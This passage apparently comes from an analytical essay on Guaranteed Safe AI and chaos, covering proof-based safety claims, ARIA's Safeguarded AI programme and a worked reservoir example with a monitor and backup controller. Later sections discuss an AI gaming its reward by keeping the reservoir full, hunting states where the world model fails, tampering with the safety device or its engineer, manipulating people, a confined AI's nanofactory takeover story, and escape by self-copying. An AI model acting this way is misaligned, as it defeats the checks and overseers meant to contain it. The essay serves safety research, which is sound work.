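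The model can represent uncertainty with probabilities. If there is no good basis for probabilities, it can instead contain a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such a set for human behaviour. It is difficult to find one that includes everything people might do but is narrow enough to prove something useful. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would do this for human psychology.

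Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that chaos makes a sufficiently accurate world model impossible. They reply that a proof can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With hourly steps over a year, the formula gives 99.1% if ε is one in a million and about 0.02% if ε is one in a thousand. A model that predicts the exact weather is almost certain to be wrong at every step beyond the predictability horizon, so the formula gives practically no assurance. A model that predicts only that rainfall will stay below some extreme limit could have a tiny ε for decades.

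Their second reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, though the assumptions can still be false.

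### Critics of the proposal

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to models and not to the physical world. He expects proofs to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain bugs, but they could not prove that the Mars landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

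Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state well enough. Google researchers spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. This is a strong objection to any proof that relies on simulating a particular person, but a much weaker one to a bound that holds from every starting state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a similar point. One reader of Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, and that these would not require simulating a human body.

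Other critics accept part of the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks that useful overestimates of real systems are infeasible, and that monitoring an AI while it runs would be pointless if a guarantee existed. The objection to monitoring seems mistaken, because a guarantee depends on premises and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. The objection to overestimates is harder to answer, because there are few examples of useful ones outside software and simple machines.

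The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the method for well-understood systems that chaos does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and calls it a poor fit for chatbots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a much more ambitious example, an AI that designs geoengineering schemes and proves that they would stabilise the climate. That proof would require predicting how a chaotic system responds to a large change, possibly near a tipping point.

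### ARIA's programme in 2026

The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on this approach. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency originally planned to demonstrate AI systems that control physical infrastructure under quantitative safety guarantees. It has since cancelled the second round of funding for those applications and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Work on general tools for modelling and proof continues.

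In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA no longer needed to fund a team to develop specialised ones. He also wanted results sooner. He did not give chaos as a reason for the pivot. Results are easier to get in software, because a program's rules are known exactly and its starting state can be too.

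Physical systems remain a longer-term aim. The programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) lists water operations and weather prediction among possible applications. For automatic control, it proposes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a single system. For scientific models with uncertain causes, it suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes research on certificates for systems with random behaviour, which could support claims about probabilities.

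### Four kinds of claim

Chaos leaves room for at least four kinds of safety claim.

| Claim | Premises | Proof needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon: nothing unsafe happens before time T | Limits on the present state and on outside influences until T | An enclosure of every reachable state | An outside influence exceeds its limit, or the enclosure grows too wide |
| Statistical: the probability of harm is at most p per year | Long-run statistics that are stable or change in a known way | A bound on the probability, or an estimate from enough simulations | The model underestimates rare events, failures share a cause, or the system tips into a new state |
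| Invariant: a quantity never crosses a limit | Correct equations near the limit, and limits on what enters the system | A conserved quantity, an absorbing set or a barrier certificate | A device breaks, or more enters than the proof allows |
| Closed-loop: the system stays near a target while a controller keeps correcting it | Sensors and controls that are accurate, fast and strong enough | A proof that each correction offsets the worst growth in error since the last | Measurements stop, corrections arrive late, or a disturbance is too strong |

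A safety claim about a system under feedback control can hold far beyond the predictability horizon, because each new measurement starts a new forecast. Each forecast only has to be accurate until the controller's next correction.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

Lorenz's simplified rule replaces M with 2M if M is below one half and with 2 − 2M if it is above. If M starts at exactly 2/3, it stays there forever, but if the starting value is off by 0.001, M becomes unpredictable after about nine steps.

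Suppose a controller measures M at each step, with an error of at most 0.001, and can add a small nudge to the next value. If M is 2/3 + e, the rule alone would make the next value 2/3 − 2e, so the controller adds twice its measured value of e. This cancels the true error and leaves only twice the measurement error, so M stays within 0.002 of 2/3 indefinitely, and no nudge has to exceed 0.006. The controller can wait for M to approach 2/3 before it starts, because chaos brings M within 0.002 of that value about once every 250 steps. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control many chaotic systems in this way, with small adjustments near an unstable orbit.

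More generally, let errors grow by a factor a between corrections, let each measurement be wrong by at most m, and let outside disturbances add at most w. If the controller can push hard enough, the error after each correction is at most

am + w

If its strongest push is U, it can reduce an error e only if a|e| − U + w is less than |e|, which means

|e| < (U − w)/(a − 1)

In the example, a is 2, U is 0.006 and w is 0, so the controller can recover from any error below 0.006. One missed correction lets an error of 0.002 grow to 0.004, which is still recoverable. A second lets it grow to 0.008, which is too large for the controller to recover from.

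The time between corrections matters most when a system is strongly chaotic. With ten corrections per Lyapunov time, errors grow between corrections by a factor a of about 1.1. With one correction every ten Lyapunov times, a is about 22,000, and the measurements would have to be extremely precise. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew.

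### A reservoir run by an AI

Suppose that an AI controls the gates of a reservoir with a surface area of 20 square kilometres. The water is 3 metres below the top of the dam. At most 500 cubic metres of water can flow in each second, and the spillway can release 600 when its gates are fully open. The level h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − release)/area

An error in the measured level does not grow on its own, so chaos affects the reservoir only through the weather that feeds it.

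Suppose that a weather forecast puts the inflow between 150 and 350 cubic metres per second for the next 72 hours, and the AI plans to release 200. The water level could then fall by up to 0.65 metres or rise by up to 1.94, so it would stay at least 1.05 metres below the top. Without the forecast, the verifier would have to allow for an inflow of 500, and could guarantee safety for only about 56 hours at the same release. But forecast ranges usually come from an ensemble, so they are not guaranteed. If rain pushes the inflow above the range, the 72-hour claim no longer holds.

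Suppose that half the spillway is blocked 0.5% of the time, which cuts its capacity to 300 cubic metres per second, and that each year has a 2% chance of a flood large enough to overflow the dam when the spillway is half blocked. If floods and blockages are independent, the probability of overflow is 0.02 × 0.005, or one in 10,000 per year. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the same kind of calculation for independent failures. But if floods carry trees into the spillway and block half of it in one flood out of ten, the probability rises to one in 500 per year. The risk over 50 years is then about 9.5% instead of 0.5%. A changing climate could raise this risk further.

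Suppose a mechanical device opens all the gates when the water comes within 0.5 metres of the top. If opening them takes two hours, the level can rise by at most another 0.18 metres. After that, at least 600 cubic metres leave each second and at most 500 enter, so the level falls by at least 0.43 metres a day. The water therefore stays at least 0.32 metres below the top, whatever the weather and however badly the AI has managed the reservoir. The proof requires that the spillway has its full capacity at that water level and that the AI cannot disable the device. If one of four equal gates jams, the capacity falls to 450 cubic metres per second, and in the worst flood the water could reach the top in about a day and a half.

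*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a simple backup could still make the system safe. Here the backup opens all the gates. If the AI can change the release every six hours, the water can rise by at most 0.54 metres between decisions. The monitor hands control to the backup whenever there is less than 1.26 metres of free space, which allows for two such periods and the time the gates take to open.

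The monitor never has to predict more than 14 hours ahead, but the protection lasts as long as the sensors and gates work. If it checks the level every hour instead, it needs only 0.36 metres of free space, which gives the AI another 18 million cubic metres of storage to use without weakening the guarantee.

### Whether the coarse variables include what matters

A specification that only requires water to stay below the top of the dam does not protect everyone. If the river downstream can carry only 400 cubic metres per second, a release of 600 will flood the people who live beside it, even if the dam meets the specification.

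A limit on the release can conflict with the limit on the water level. If the release is at most 400, an inflow of 500 can raise the water by 0.43 metres a day and fill the 3 metres of free space in about seven days. If the flood could last longer, the operator cannot permanently guarantee both limits and has to rely on a forecast of the flood's length, release water in advance or build more storage. Writing down both limits lets the operator find this conflict before a flood.

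Nobody can prove that a list of such limits is complete. A monitor that measures only the variables in the model will not help find omissions, so finding them depends on people who know the place, including those who live downstream.

### Harm to individuals and harm from one small event

Even when the yearly risk of overflow is low, a sudden release can drown someone fishing below the dam. This kind of harm usually happens within minutes and through a mechanism people understand, so a short-horizon claim can cover it. For example, the gates could open slowly, after a siren, and only when cameras show nobody on the bank. This would not protect someone the cameras miss.

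Some disasters grow from one small event, such as the escape of a single virus. The effects of that event don't average out over many people if the virus multiplies and spreads to all of them. Nobody could predict the course of the epidemic in detail, but a verifier can try to rule out the event that starts it. This is the reasoning behind a DNA synthesiser designed not to make certain pathogens. This approach works only for dangers that someone has thought to include.

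The remaining harms, like the distant storm that follows a robot's detour, can't be foreseen from any mechanism within the predictability horizon. Ammann's thesis suggests specifications that limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That standard would permit the detour but still count any risk that a large fleet of robots adds.

### An AI that seeks out rare states

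A statistical claim usually describes a system under ordinary operation, but an AI pursuing a goal may operate it differently. Suppose a reservoir overflows only if a large flood arrives when it is nearly full, and it was nearly full during 5% of past large floods. An AI rewarded for generating electricity might keep it nearly full all year, because water that falls further produces more power. With the same weather and the same dam, the risk of overflow would then be 20 times higher.

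Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications have a similar problem, because a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it. The AI might also find states in which the world model is wrong, and a harmful plan could pass the verifier there.

One remedy is to calculate the risk under the worst policy the AI could choose, instead of under past operators' policies. Another is to approve a fixed policy for a limited time, test it and require a new proof before renewing the approval. The spillway device needs neither, because its guarantee covers every action the AI can take with the gates. For a capable optimiser, claims that hold for every permitted action are much safer than claims based on past frequencies, though the former still fail if the AI can reach something outside the model, such as the device's power supply or the engineer who maintains it.

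### What chaos implies for powerful AI

Chaos also limits what an AI can predict, and some researchers think this would limit its power over people. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that even unlimited computing power would not remove this limit. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic, the AI could not predict how someone would respond to everything it might say, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

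AI Impacts applies this to a story sometimes told about a confined AI. The AI makes a remark that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this starts a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly nanofactories. Chaos makes such a plan practically impossible, because small unknown influences would soon change each stage.

Heninger and Johnson accept that an AI could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems. They add that even statistical prediction may fail if the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system starts. AI Impacts doubts that people assisted by weaker AI could compete with a superintelligence, since many things that people predict badly are not inherently unpredictable.

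Several readers disputed the argument in comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that people can prepare for weather they cannot predict by packing both a raincoat and sunscreen. The same reader noted that skilled pinball players keep the ball where they can control it, away from the more chaotic parts of the board. Others observed that human manipulators already succeed without predicting their victims' behaviour in detail.

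Another commenter argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer because a tiny push can have a large effect, but this is true only for someone who can measure the system accurately enough and keep correcting it. A further reply was that other people can also correct the system, and may undo a small push before it grows. If a person's behaviour is chaotic in the relevant way, an AI might have to keep intervening to maintain its influence, and some time away from the AI could be enough to end that influence.

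The critics are right that limits on prediction do not set equal limits on control. The controller of Lorenz's rule can hold the system in place for thousands of steps, even though it cannot forecast ten uncontrolled ones. Heninger and Johnson's argument is strongest for plans that an AI must set in motion and then leave alone, and it gives little reassurance about an AI that can watch the results and adjust.

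Access to feedback therefore matters when trying to contain an AI. Cutting off its sensors or delaying its actions would weaken its control of a chaotic system, often within a few Lyapunov times. This would do much less to stop a plan that does not depend on chaos, such as the AI copying itself to another computer, where the copy could run unattended for years.
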